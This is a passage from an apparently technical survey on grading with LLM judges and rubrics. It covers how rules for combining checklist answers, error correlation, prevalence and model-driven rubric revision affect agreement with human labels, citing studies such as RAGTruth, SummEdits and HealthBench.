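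Even if a judge answers every check correctly, the grade can still be wrong, because a checklist can measure something different from what the grade measures. Xie and colleagues' checklists include the key steps of a standard solution. Solutions with the correct final answer passed only 74.2% of these checks, while those with an incorrect answer passed 24.7%. In one problem, x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and the task is to find xy + 1/(xy), which is 10. The first check is whether the two equations are multiplied together. A student who solves for x and y instead also gets 10, but fails that check. A judge and an annotator would agree that the solution fails the check, but a teacher grading the whole solution would still mark it correct.

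## Turning many small answers into one verdict

The rule for combining the small answers determines whether a few wrong ones change the verdict on the whole text. For example, *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collects answers and summaries that language models wrote from supplied passages. Annotators marked every stretch of text that contradicted the passages or had no basis in them. A response with nothing marked counts as faithful.

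One question was why Oracle has two CEOs. According to the passages, Larry Ellison stepped down and named two people to share the job, and one model gave his departure as the reason. The annotators marked nothing in this answer. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model grade it with ten general checks that another Claude model had written. The judge answered "yes" to eight checks and "no" to two, one against inferences that go beyond the source and one against unsupported answers. If a faithful answer should pass every check, the judge was right on eight of the ten, but the answer still failed under the all-must-pass rule.

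### Five rules for the same ten answers

Another model's answer to the Oracle question added that the company wanted a smooth transition and continued growth, which the passages don't say. The annotators marked it unfaithful, and it failed four checks. The table applies five common rules to both answers. For the weighted sum, suppose a broad check against unsupported claims, which only the unfaithful answer failed, is worth 28 points and the other nine checks are worth 8 each.

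| Rule | How it works | Faithful answer (2 failures) | Unfaithful answer (4 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-must-pass | Any failure fails the text | Fail | Fail |
| At most one failure | Two failures fail the text | Fail | Fail |
| Share passed | Checks passed, divided by all checks | 80% | 60% |
| Weighted sum | Points for the checks passed | 84 of 100 | 48 of 100 |
| Majority | More than half must pass | Pass | Pass |

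Both answers pass under a majority rule, because one invented reason doesn't affect most of the checks. A share of checks passed or a weighted sum gives a verdict only once someone sets a pass mark. A mark of 70 would separate these two answers, but if it is chosen after seeing the labels, that separation is weak evidence that it would work on other texts.

Benchmarks from 2026 use different rules to combine answers. In *CXBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on customer-service work in regulated industries, the judge rates each finding as critical, major or minor, but any failed finding, whatever its severity, fails its part of the evaluation. *FinFIRST* (2026) tests financial research with 701 checks across 123 questions. It reports the share of checks passed, a score weighted by experts and an all-must-pass result side by side, so readers can see how much the rule affects the result.

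Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *AsymmetryZero*, combine two of the rules. Five judges vote on each check, and the check passes only with a strict majority. If vᵢ is 1 when check i passes and 0 when it fails, and wᵢ is its weight, the score is

S = Σ wᵢvᵢ

and the text passes if S reaches a set mark.

Weights are useful because parts differ in importance. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022) estimated the truth of 50 claims by counting the answers to sub-questions. One claim had two "yes" and two "no" answers, so the count gave "half-true", but the sub-questions were not equally important and the correct label was "barely true".

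Even good weights don't account for checks that depend on one another. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, points out that a plain weighted sum can give credit for a criterion whose prerequisite has failed. For example, a summary that names the wrong library shouldn't earn points for giving the right closing date.

### How small errors add up

Under all-must-pass, a good text passes only if the judge avoids a wrong "no" on every check. If eⱼ is the chance of a wrong "no" on check j and the errors are independent, the chance that the text passes is the product

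(1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

If each check wrongly fails 5% of good texts and the errors are independent, a good text passes all n checks with probability 0.95ⁿ. So 77% of good texts would pass five checks, 60% would pass ten and 36% would pass twenty, even though each check alone is right about 95% of good texts. For 90% of good texts to pass ten checks, the error rate on each check would have to be about 1%.

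If a text must pass all ten checks, more good texts pass when the checks' errors are correlated. With 95% accuracy, each check wrongly fails 5% of good texts. If no two checks wrongly fail the same text, 10 × 5% = 50% of good texts fail. If all ten wrongly fail the same texts, only 5% fail. So between 50% and 95% of good texts pass, depending on how much the errors overlap.

Overlap is less welcome on flawed texts, because two checks that could each catch the same flaw are a safeguard only if the judge doesn't miss it on both. Assuming that a judge's answers about the same text are independent is convenient but often wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found an average residual correlation of 0.26 between a judge's scores on different criteria. Human raters show this "halo" too, in some cases more strongly.

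In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 artificial answers to science questions, each against a list of ten points. The correct verdict on each point was known in advance, and the model got 85 of the 1,800 verdicts wrong (4.7%). These errors were clustered. Three of the 13 questions accounted for 46 of them, and the number of errors per answer had a variance of 0.72, compared with the 0.47 expected if errors were independent.

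When an answer needed between four and seven points to pass, the judge's pass-or-fail verdict was right 90 to 96% of the time. Under such a rule, a mistake on one point matters only if the answer is close to the pass mark. Requiring every point would also have produced few false fails, because the judge wrongly rejected only 0.1% of the points that were present. But it accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing. It gave full marks to nine answers when only six deserved them, so at least three of those nine would have passed wrongly. An overall error rate is not enough to predict how a rule will behave, because wrongly rejecting a point and wrongly accepting one affect the verdict differently.

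Having several judges vote on each check helps only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined three LLM judges' verdicts on 84 items that one model had gotten wrong with high confidence. Of the 252 verdicts, 218 repeated the model's error, compared with about 121 expected. A majority vote among those judges would have kept most of the errors.

A sum is less sensitive to individual errors, since a wrong "yes" can offset a wrong "no". When Looram and colleagues replaced a jury of five large models with five small ones, about 16% of the decisions on individual checks changed, but most of the differences canceled out in the task scores. This shows that the scores were stable, but it can't show whether they were right because the comparison didn't involve human labels.

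### What makes a checklist strict

When a judge fails too many good texts, a developer could change the model or the rubric. Asgari and colleagues tested which was responsible, using reports from automated security reviews of 12 invented cloud systems, each with two planted problems. Of the reports, 24 were correct and 48 had a single flaw, such as a missed problem, an invented one or an exaggerated threat. The researchers labelled the reports according to how they had built them, so this part of the study doesn't measure agreement with human annotators.

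In one system, anyone can read a storage container that holds payroll files, and the system keeps no log of who has read them. A correct report mentions both problems. One of the six hand-written checks for this system is whether the report mentions the missing log. The 12 checks written by Claude Opus 5.5 also cover whether the report recommends closing public access and whether it mentions that the storage accounts lack protective locks, and the correct reports do neither of these things.

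The researchers presented each set of checks in three ways. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, these are the shares of correct reports that passed:

| | Yes/no checklist | Read as one paragraph | Each check scored 1–5, with 4 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written checks | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Generated checks | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

The hand-written and generated sets of checks both caught every flawed report. Changing the judge made little difference to the yes/no results. Across Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the hand-written checks passed 96 to 100% of correct reports, while the generated ones passed 0 to 4%.

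In this comparison, the choice of checks clearly mattered more than the choice of judge, but the checks had more room to differ. All three judges are recent models from one company, while the two rubrics apply different standards. An author who knew the planted problems wrote the hand-written checks. Opus was given only a description of each system and an instruction to write exactly 12 checks, and it wasn't told that recommendations were optional. The result is therefore weak evidence that people write better checks than models do, but much stronger evidence that a few unnecessary requirements can make nearly every good text fail, whichever of the three judges applies them.

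The choice of judge mattered more when the instructions were vague. With a general scale from 1 to 5 on which only a 5 passed, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. When the researchers asked only for a verdict, without telling the judges to check for completeness, all three passed every correct report. They also passed most of the reports that had missed a problem (75% with Opus, 83% with Haiku and 100% with Sonnet).

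Adding checks sometimes helped. Going from two hand-written checks to six raised the share of flawed reports caught from 52% to 100%, with no change in the share of correct reports that passed. With just the first four generated checks, only 21% of correct reports passed, and with the first eight, 2% did.

Across 12 versions of the rubrics, the product formula predicted the share of correct reports passed to within 2 points. This is only limited evidence that the errors are independent, because many of the failures were systematic. If a check fails every correct report for a system, the formula correctly predicts a share of zero whether or not the other errors are independent.

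### Allowing one failure

A different generated rubric, with about eight checks per system, passed 5.6% of the 36 correct reports in a larger set. Another 23 failed exactly one check, so allowing one failure raised the pass rate to 69.4% without changing any of the judge's answers. Three rounds of rewording by a model had left the pass rate at 5.6%.

The looser rule, which allows one failed check, also lets flawed reports through. For the payroll system, the hand-written checks caught five flawed reports, but four of them failed only one check and would have passed under this rule. The rule suits a rubric whose checks overlap enough that a real flaw triggers several of them. When each check covers a different flaw, removing the unnecessary requirement is safer than excusing any single failure.

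The aggregation rule is likely to matter much more for pass-or-fail labels than for rankings. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of weighting the same criteria and judge's answers. Depending on the weighting, the better response scored higher in 72.2% to 73.2% of pairs with one judge, and in 71.3% to 73.3% with another. These small differences seem to contradict the point above, but all four methods were weighted sums, and choosing the better of two responses requires no pass mark. If a rubric takes 20 points from both responses for omitting something they didn't need to include, their order stays the same, yet both may fall below a pass mark.

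### The same problem with human labels

Asgari and colleagues repeated the test on two datasets with human labels. They used 160 responses from RAGTruth and 146 summaries of conversations and meetings from SummEdits, half of them good in each case. Opus wrote ten general checks for each dataset in order of importance, so the researchers could also test the first three and the first six. The kappas follow from the two rates they published:

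| Sonnet's instructions | RAGTruth: good passed | RAGTruth: bad caught | Kappa | SummEdits: good passed | SummEdits: bad caught | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict, no checks | 80.6% | 88.1% | 0.69 | 91.1% | 76.0% | 0.67 |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% | 0.70 | 86.3% | 77.4% | 0.64 |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% | 0.52 | 79.5% | 80.8% | 0.60 |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% | 0.36 | 76.7% | 83.6% | 0.60 |

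On RAGTruth, verdicts based on three checks matched the annotators' labels about as well as holistic verdicts did, but using ten checks cut kappa almost in half. Ten checks led to failing verdicts on about half of the faithful responses that the holistic judge had passed. On SummEdits, kappa fell much less because consistent summaries seldom lacked anything the checks required.

All-must-pass isn't necessarily the wrong rule for RAGTruth, because the human labels follow a similar one: a single marked stretch of text makes a response unfaithful. The annotators agreed quite well when they applied it. Niu and colleagues report that two annotators gave the same label to 91.8% of whole responses but matched on only 78.8% of the marked stretches. Two people can mark different phrases in a response and still both call it unfaithful. (If each annotator flagged responses at the dataset's overall rate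 of 43%, the 91.8% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83.)

Some checks ruled out things the annotators accepted. Depending on the run, 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions failed the check against going beyond what the source directly supports, and 15 to 17 failed a check against merging information from different passages. But anyone answering a question from several passages has to combine them and draw small inferences, as the Oracle answer does.

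When Sonnet read the same ten checks as a single paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75% of faithful responses instead of 41%. Asgari and colleagues attribute this to aggregation, since a judge reading the standard as a whole doesn't fail a good response over one borderline inference. That is plausible, and it would also explain why the paragraph made no difference on the security reports, where content was clearly missing. But a judge that doesn't have to answer each check may also examine the text less closely, and we can't tell from the pass rate for faithful responses which explanation is right.

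### Dividing credit and blame among the checks

A developer whose rubric is too strict needs to know which checks to remove. Counting how often each check fails a text is misleading, because one flawed text that fails three checks is counted three times. Asgari and colleagues instead use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The players join in a random order, and each player's value is the average change in the result when that player joins. Here the players are the checks, and the result is 1 if the checks that have joined so far fail the text and 0 if they pass it.

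Calculating a Shapley value normally means considering every possible subset of players, or 1,024 subsets for ten checks. Under all-must-pass there is a much simpler formula. If F is the set of checks that received a "no" for a given text, and |F| is the number of checks in it, then

value of a check = 1/|F| if the check is in F, and 0 otherwise

A check outside F never fails the text, so adding it doesn't change the result. The result changes from 0 to 1 exactly once, when the first member of F is added. In a random order, each member of F is equally likely to be first, so each has a value of 1/|F|.

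For example, a model-revised version of the payroll rubric failed a correct report on three checks, which required it to recommend closing public access (R), mention that a second account also lacked logs (L), and mention missing locks or file recovery (M). The three checks can be added in six orders: RLM, RML, LRM, LMR, MRL and MLR. Each check comes first in two of the six, so each gets 1/3 of the blame. The rubric's other six checks get none, wherever they fall in the order.

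All three correct reports for that system failed the same three checks, so R, L and M each have a total blame of 1. Removing any one of these checks would not make any of the reports pass, because each report would still fail the other two. Blame shows which checks are involved in false fails, but a developer still has to look at which ones fail together.

For flawed texts, the same number is a credit. Two flawed reports failed only the hand-written check against invented problems, and a third failed that check and three others, so the check's credit is 1 + 1 + 1/4 = 2.25. The first two reports are "unique catches", which would pass without this check. A credit of zero may mean that the check is useless or that the test set doesn't contain the flaw it looks for.

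The values add up to the rubric's overall results. On the set with 36 correct and 72 flawed reports, the generated rubric's total blame was 34, one for each correct report it failed. The hand-written checks had a total blame of 1 and a total credit of 60. Each of the 12 flawed reports they missed left out a real problem that whoever wrote the checks didn't know about.

The method assumes that a judge would answer each check the same way without the others. In the tests with shorter and longer checklists, 2.1 to 3.5% of answers changed, hardly more than the 0 to 3.2% that changed when the researchers reran the same rubric. The assumption would be riskier for judges whose answers shift when they receive many checks in one call. The formula also extends to the rule that allows one failure. The members of F still share the outcome equally, but only if there are at least two. The formula doesn't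 extend to weighted sums, where a heavier check can contribute more to a text's failure.

### Why accuracy can hide false fails

Developers often test a judge by planting errors in good texts, which tends to produce a test set with many more bad texts than good ones. If d is the share of flawed texts, then

accuracy = d × (share of flawed texts caught) + (1 − d) × (share of correct texts passed)

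When d is large, the false fails hardly count. These are the results for the two rubrics on the larger set of security reports, with accuracy and kappa worked out for two different mixes of texts:

| | Generated checks | Hand-written checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports passed | 5.6% | 97.2% |
| Flawed reports caught | 98.6% | 83.3% |
| Accuracy if 90% are flawed | 89% | 85% |
| Accuracy if half are flawed | 52% | 90% |
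| Kappa if 90% are flawed | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Kappa if half are flawed | 0.04 | 0.81 |

On a set where 90% of the reports are flawed, the generated rubric has the higher accuracy even though it fails nearly every report. A program that failed every report would be 90% accurate. Kappa doesn't reward failing everything in the same way, but it still depends on prevalence, and the hand-written rubric's kappa drops from 0.81 to 0.49.

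Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging the two rates, which gives 52% for the generated rubric and 90% for the hand-written one on any mix. Their argument concerns what judges are often for, which is comparing systems. Suppose a judge flags a share C of flawed texts and a share E of correct ones. If one system produces flawed texts more often than another, the difference the judge measures is

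measured difference = (C − E) × true difference

For the generated rubric, C − E is 0.986 − 0.944, or about 0.04. If one system wrote flawed reports 20 percentage points more often than another, the generated rubric would show a gap of less than 1 point, while the hand-written rubric would show a gap of about 16.

An average can still hide which kind of error a judge makes more often. On SummEdits, six checks and ten checks both have a balanced accuracy of about 80%, but the longer list wrongly rejects more of the consistent summaries and catches more of the inconsistent ones. Which list is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is, so a developer needs to see both error rates.

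## Revising a rubric without human labels

The most direct way to fix a rubric is to compare its verdicts with human labels and change the checks that cause errors, but labels take time and money to collect. Developers can instead revise a rubric using only language models. They can have a model rewrite the criteria on which several LLM judges disagree, or review the whole rubric for gaps and ambiguity.

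### Rewriting the criteria that judges dispute

If five judges split over whether a summary is "coherent", the rubric may allow more than one reading of the word. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether rewriting disputed criteria improves agreement. They used 400 news summaries from SummEval, 360 chatbot replies from a dataset called USR, and 1,000 items from HealthBench, in which physicians had marked whether a medical answer met a criterion. The procedure had four steps:

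1. Claude Opus 5.5 split the SummEval and USR annotation guidelines into 41 sub-criteria. HealthBench already had 34 separate criteria, which brought the total to 75.
2. Five judges (three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) passed or failed each sub-criterion on a fifth of the data.
3. For each sub-criterion, Han and Kim calculated how often the ten possible pairs of judges disagreed. A three-to-two split, for example, means that six pairs disagree.
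4. Opus rewrote the most disputed sub-criteria, up to half of those for each quality and never more than five. It saw the items that had divided the judges, along with their reasons.

Opus rewrote 23 sub-criteria without any human labels. As a control, it also rewrote 23 of the remaining sub-criteria, chosen at random, under the same instructions. Without this control, a gain might only show that almost any edit helps.

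The judges then scored the rest of the data. Han and Kim had fixed their hypotheses and tests beforehand. They counted a change in inter-judge alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. These are the nine planned comparisons, with intervals in parentheses:

| Dataset | Inter-judge alpha, against the original rubric | Agreement with people, against the original rubric | Inter-judge alpha, against the random control |
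|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, rewriting the rubric clearly made the judges more consistent with one another, and the control shows that the choice of sub-criteria mattered. But agreement with the experts, measured by Kendall's tau, did not detectably change. The upper end of the interval is a gain of about 0.02.

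That tau compares the experts with the average of the five judges, and averaging already cancels some of the judges' individual quirks. Someone who uses a single judge might therefore benefit more than the table suggests, but the extra benefit is probably small. If the SummEval figures behaved like ordinary correlations, a typical single judge would gain only about 0.01.

Neither kind of agreement met its criterion for an effect on HealthBench or USR. Agreement with the human labels fell on HealthBench, but the decline was not significant after correction for the nine tests. Opus edited only five of HealthBench's 34 criteria, and those five applied to 15% of the test items, so even a useful edit would have been hard to detect.

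Han and Kim also tested the list of sub-criteria before any rewriting, which shows the effect of decomposition alone. The judges still gave one overall score, and the list did not help them apply the standard. Inter-judge alpha fell slightly on SummEval (0.577 to 0.556) and HealthBench (0.375 to 0.358), and hardly changed on USR. Tau with the SummEval experts fell from 0.501 to 0.480, a difference that chance could explain.

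Scores from the control rubric, whose edits were chosen at random, agreed with human labels slightly more than scores from the targeted rubric did on all three datasets. On SummEval the gap was 0.022, with an interval that just touched zero. This evidence is too weak to show that editing disputed criteria does harm, but it doesn't support using inter-judge agreement as the goal.

### How judges settle on the wrong reading

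Suppose a criterion says that a summary must "get the main facts right", and five judges apply it to the sentence about the Elm Street library closing in March. Three pass the sentence because the gist is right and two fail it because of the date, so four of the ten pairs of judges agree. If the annotators failed the sentence, two of the five judges agree with them.

A model could clarify the criterion by adding that small date errors are acceptable. All five judges would then pass the sentence, raising inter-judge agreement to 100% and lowering judge–human agreement to zero. If the model instead added that any wrong date is a failure, both would be 100%. The split among the judges shows that the criterion needs clarifying, but not which reading the annotators held. Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement to locate unclear criteria, and a small set of human labels or the original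 annotation instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

The procedure also can't find a criterion that every judge misreads in the same way. Under one HealthBench criterion, an answer passes only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed an answer that contained only follow-up questions. Haiku correctly explained that the answer should fail, then passed it anyway. If all five judges had made this mistake, there would have been no disagreement on the criterion, and Opus would not have revised it.

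Some disagreement comes from how judges weigh qualities rather than from unclear wording. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 19 judges picked the better of two responses and also compared the responses on separate attributes. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attributes. In one case, the judges split 8 to 11 over advice on home workouts, although all 19 found one response more specific and nearly all found the other more insightful. A clearer definition of "specific" would not settle that split, because the judges differed over how much each quality should count.

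Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, developed a test for whether judges that agree with one another are also measuring what people measure. It treats a rater's scores as an arrow in space, with one coordinate per item, after subtracting the rater's average score. For two raters whose scores have a correlation of r, the angle between the arrows is

θ = arccos |r|

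A correlation of 1 gives an angle of 0°, a correlation of 0.5 gives 60°, and unrelated scores give 90°. The angle contains the same information as the correlation, but makes it easier to picture a group of judges whose scores point in a shared direction that differs from the direction of the human scores.

The fairest comparison measures judges and people against the same target. Comparing a judge with the average of three people's scores, but people only with each other, favors the judge because the average is less noisy than one person's scores. Mukherjee and colleagues instead set one person aside, then measured how far that person's scores and each judge's scores were from the average of the other two people's.

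The study covers 42 judges, 27 of them trained or adjusted versions of other models. Its main comparison uses only five, because just one of its two benchmarks has three separate human ratings per item. That benchmark contains 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages:

| | Language quality | Hallucinations | Task quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge–judge correlation | 0.356 | 0.349 | 0.530 |
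| Human–human correlation | 0.357 | 0.364 | 0.474 |
| Judge–human correlation | 0.207 | 0.239 | 0.418 |
| Judge–human as a share of human–human | 58% | 66% | 88% |
| Average judge's angle from two people's average | 75.4° | 73.1° | 60.7° |
| Held-out person's angle from the same average | 64.4° | 63.8° | 56.4° |

On the first two rubrics, judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but agreed much less with people. Random error alone would not explain this. If judges and people were responding to the same quality, each with independent errors, the expected judge–human correlation would be the square root of the product of the judge–judge and human–human correlations. That is about 0.36 for both rubrics, but the actual correlations were 0.21 and 0.24. The judges must share some standard that the people don't, or give little weight to something the people care about. *EvalSafetyGap*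 (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, uses "meta-evaluation drift" for the risk that models evaluating models become consistent while moving away from human judgment.

Most of the gap closes for task quality, which measures whether an answer meets constraints that a rater can verify. The same calculation gives an expected correlation of 0.50, and the actual correlation is 0.42. But task quality is the only verifiable rubric in the study. Mukherjee and colleagues class hallucinations as subjective, which is debatable because a rater can often look up whether a claim in an answer is invented.

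Averaging all five judges made them much more useful, reducing the angle to 67.6° for language quality and 65.5° for hallucinations, but they were still slightly worse than one person. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges gives 66.5° and 64.6°, which are about two degrees and one degree worse than one person. These gaps remain because averaging doesn't remove the errors that judges share.

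### Asking a model to review the rubric

A model reviewing a rubric has the same difficulty, because it also has to guess what the annotators wanted. Asgari and colleagues tested this with their all-must-pass rubrics for security reports. Claude models reviewed the rubrics over four rounds, looking for ambiguity, gaps and flaws that no check would catch. The models had the system descriptions and the current checks but no labeled reports.

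People wrote one of the two starting rubrics. The other was the generated rubric that had passed only 5.6% of correct reports, which Opus then revised once after seeing 36 labeled reports. The revision raised that figure to between 81 and 83%, and the rubric still caught every flawed report. Opus had learned from the labels that advice on fixing the problems was optional. It had also added an open-ended check on whether the report mentioned every other real weakness, which could catch omissions nobody had anticipated.

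| Reviewer | Hand-written rubric: correct reports passed | Label-taught rubric: unanticipated omissions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 97.2% | 100% |
| Opus, two runs | 5.6% and 11.1% | 25.0% and 8.3% |
| Sonnet | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Haiku | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Opus, number of checks fixed | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| Opus, may only delete or merge checks | 100% | 100% |

The reviewers made the hand-written rubric too strict, mainly by requiring reports to recommend fixes. They made the label-taught rubric too lenient by removing or narrowing its open-ended check. Opus deleted the check from nearly every system's rubric, in one case calling it "the vague completeness check". Sonnet replaced it with a list of expected weaknesses, which can't catch an omission that isn't on the list. In several rubrics, Haiku wrote into the check that there was nothing further to find.

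Across 12 series of revisions, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flawed report that every other check missed, while only two had contributed to failing a correct one. Asgari and colleagues conclude that each model moved the rubric toward its own standard for a good report.

The instructions probably contributed, because a model told to look for gaps will tend to add requirements, and the reviewers weren't told that recommendations were optional or that the "vague" check came from labeled examples. The additions raised the share of unanticipated omissions that the hand-written rubric caught from zero to as much as 91.7%, but a rubric that fails nearly every correct report is of little use. A fairer test of self-review would tell the model what the task requires.

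In another experiment, Opus wrote test reports that should pass or fail, a judge graded them using the generated rubric, and Opus revised the rubric wherever a grade differed from the intended result. The grades matched the intended results on at least 71 of 72 test reports in every round, but the rubric passed no more of the real correct reports than before. Opus had included recommendations in its own examples of good reports, so the tests could not show that the rubric was wrong to require them.

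SummEdits and RAGTruth, which have human labels, show what self-review does to judge–human agreement. Opus first revised general checklists using 46 labeled summaries from SummEdits and 48 labeled responses from RAGTruth, then reviewed the results for two rounds without labels. These results are for texts from other sources, and the kappas follow from the published rates:

| Checklist | SummEdits: good passed / bad caught | Kappa | RAGTruth: good passed / bad caught | Kappa |
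|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Opus | 72.5% / 79.6% | 0.52 | 42.9% / 91.1% | 0.34 |
| Revised with labels | 78.4% / 81.6% | 0.60 | 71.4% / 89.3% | 0.61 |
| Then reviewed without labels | 58.8% / 85.7% | 0.44 | 48.2% / 94.6% | 0.43 |

Revising the checklist with fewer than 50 human labels raised kappa on RAGTruth from 0.34 to 0.61, but two rounds of self-review undid most of the gain. The labels had shown that annotators accepted small inaccuracies in minor details. In its first review, Opus removed this exception from the checklist, explaining that a misquoted number or date is unfaithful even in a minor detail. That standard is reasonable, but the annotators didn't use it. On SummEdits, the reviewed checklist was worse than the one Opus had written before seeing any labels.

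### Deciding which revisions to accept

Asgari and colleagues then tried requiring revisions to pass a check before being adopted, as with software changes. The simplest check tests the whole revised rubric on labeled examples and rejects it if performance drops. This protected most rubrics but missed damage that the examples didn't cover. One of Sonnet's revisions changed no verdict on the four systems used for testing, yet it cut the share of correct reports passed on the other eight from 95.8% to 70.8%.

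The most reliable version froze every check that came from a person or from labeled data, so a model could not delete or rewrite it. It also used labels to judge each remaining change separately, blocking any new check that failed a correct text and any deletion of the only check that caught a flawed text.

Labels and freezing each cover a weakness in the other. Labels alone did not preserve the open-ended check. Each system had only one report with an unanticipated omission, and the researchers set aside a report's own label when deciding its verdict, so no evidence remained that the check was needed. Freezing alone allowed new checks that wrongly failed a minority of reports.

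Together, they kept nine of the ten series of revisions within five points of their starting quality. In the tenth, Sonnet had reworded a check so heavily that the software treated it as new. After two rounds of controlled review, kappa rose from 0.61 to 0.63 on RAGTruth. On SummEdits it fell from 0.60 to 0.54, because some lessons from the labels were in individual clauses that the freeze did not cover.

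These results show that the controls prevent damage, but a developer could avoid the same damage by skipping the review. A controlled review is worth running only if it sometimes improves the rubric, which it rarely did. In one RAGTruth series, where Opus had to keep the number of checks fixed, controls based on labels alone produced a checklist that passed 85.7% of faithful responses and caught 92.9% of unfaithful ones, for a kappa of 0.79. This large improvement was the best result among many combinations of series and control, so it may be partly due to luck.

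A simpler precaution is to allow a model only to delete or merge checks. This did no harm on the security reports, but on SummEdits it lowered the share of good summaries that passed from 78.4% to 70.6%, because merging produced longer checks with more ways to fail.

### Dropping criteria instead of rewriting them

Judge disagreement may be more useful for deciding what to remove. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, drop criteria that judges can't apply consistently. If the judges all agree on a criterion for a of the n texts they grade, its score is

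(a + 1) / (n + 2)

and the strictest version of the filter keeps only criteria that score at least 0.8. With ten texts, a criterion on which the judges are unanimous nine times scores 0.83 and stays, while one with eight unanimous verdicts scores 0.75 and goes.

An earlier filter required the judges to agree on every text, which gets harder to meet as a benchmark grows. If three judges each make independent errors on 4.5% of texts, they all agree on about 87% of them. Only about a quarter of criteria this good would then pass a test on ten texts, and about 6% would pass on twenty.

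On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks, the new filter raised kappa between the judges' majority verdict and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. This result and Han and Kim's measure different things, so they need not conflict, even though both methods start from judge disagreement. Han and Kim reworded the rubric and kept the items the same, whereas Chen and colleagues removed the criteria that judges found hardest. Removing those criteria could raise kappa without making any verdict more accurate, much as kappa rose when Cresta's team removed disputed claims from its benchmark.

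The filter may still be useful, because a benchmark does not need every possible criterion, but it may remove something important along with the ambiguity. The paper doesn't report how many JudgmentBench criteria the filter kept, but on two sets of financial tasks it discarded more than half. A criterion's score was also only weakly correlated with its agreement with the human labels on JudgmentBench (0.127). Although the method is meant to work without human labels, the paper elsewhere describes the JudgmentBench panel as a mix of people and models. If human votes helped to select the criteria, the gain does not show what LLM judges can achieve alone.

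*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) uses preference labels to decide which criteria to drop. A model first compares pairs of responses and proposes criteria that distinguish them, such as length or factual support. The method then keeps a criterion only if the preferred response usually scores higher on it. Two responses often differ in length, but if people prefer the longer one only half the time, length doesn't predict their preference and the method drops it.

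This selection raised the judges' accuracy at predicting the preferred response from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over three judges and four datasets. Agreement among the judges fell slightly, from an alpha of 0.531 to 0.499. Both changes were the reverse of what happened on SummEval. Among the rubrics from other methods that Roy and colleagues tested, the one with the lowest inter-judge alpha (0.319) had the highest accuracy (68.7%), though most of the accuracies were within about a point of each other.

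The improvement is modest, and the smallest judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, did worse with the selected rubric than with no rubric. The preferences in one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, come from an AI model, so the average does not measure only agreement with humans.

### When people's own criteria change

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people often don't know what they want before they start grading, although using human labels to settle a rubric assumes that they do. Nine developers used a tool called EvalGen to build checks for a model that extracted the names of people and organizations from tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, had the developers mark outputs good or bad, and chose the checks that best matched their marks.

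The developers changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Two began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Others added criteria when they saw a kind of mistake they had not expected. One developer twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks, so some of the final labels did not reflect that person's current opinion.

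Some differences between the developers appeared only when a written criterion became a working check. They all wanted to exclude hashtags, and two of them received the same check, which looked for the # symbol. It worked for the developer who wanted "Nike" extracted from "#Nike", but not for the one who wanted the name left out altogether.

Human involvement in choosing criteria still seemed to help. In a separate test on product descriptions, EvalGen produced four checks from criteria that people had confirmed, and these caught 73% of the bad outputs. A fully automatic tool produced nine checks that caught 49%. Both sets of checks wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. On medical transcripts, the two tools caught the same share of bad outputs, but EvalGen used fewer checks. The same researchers chose the criteria and graded the outputs, so the criteria were likely to fit the labels.

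A study of nine developers working for up to 40 minutes each can't show whether criteria eventually stop changing. Shankar and colleagues suspect that the criteria may keep changing because new outputs raise new questions. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which builds on their work, derives criteria from examples that people have already scored, by identifying what texts with the same score have in common and how they differ from texts with other scores.

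If the annotators' standard changes partway through a project, a judge tuned to the early labels will appear to get worse on the later ones. Having the annotators regrade a few items can reveal the change. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate a set of control ideas in two rounds, then subtracted each person's change on those ideas from their other second-round ratings. The same approach could help distinguish an improvement in the rubric from a change in the annotators' standard.

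## Cases on which the annotators themselves disagree

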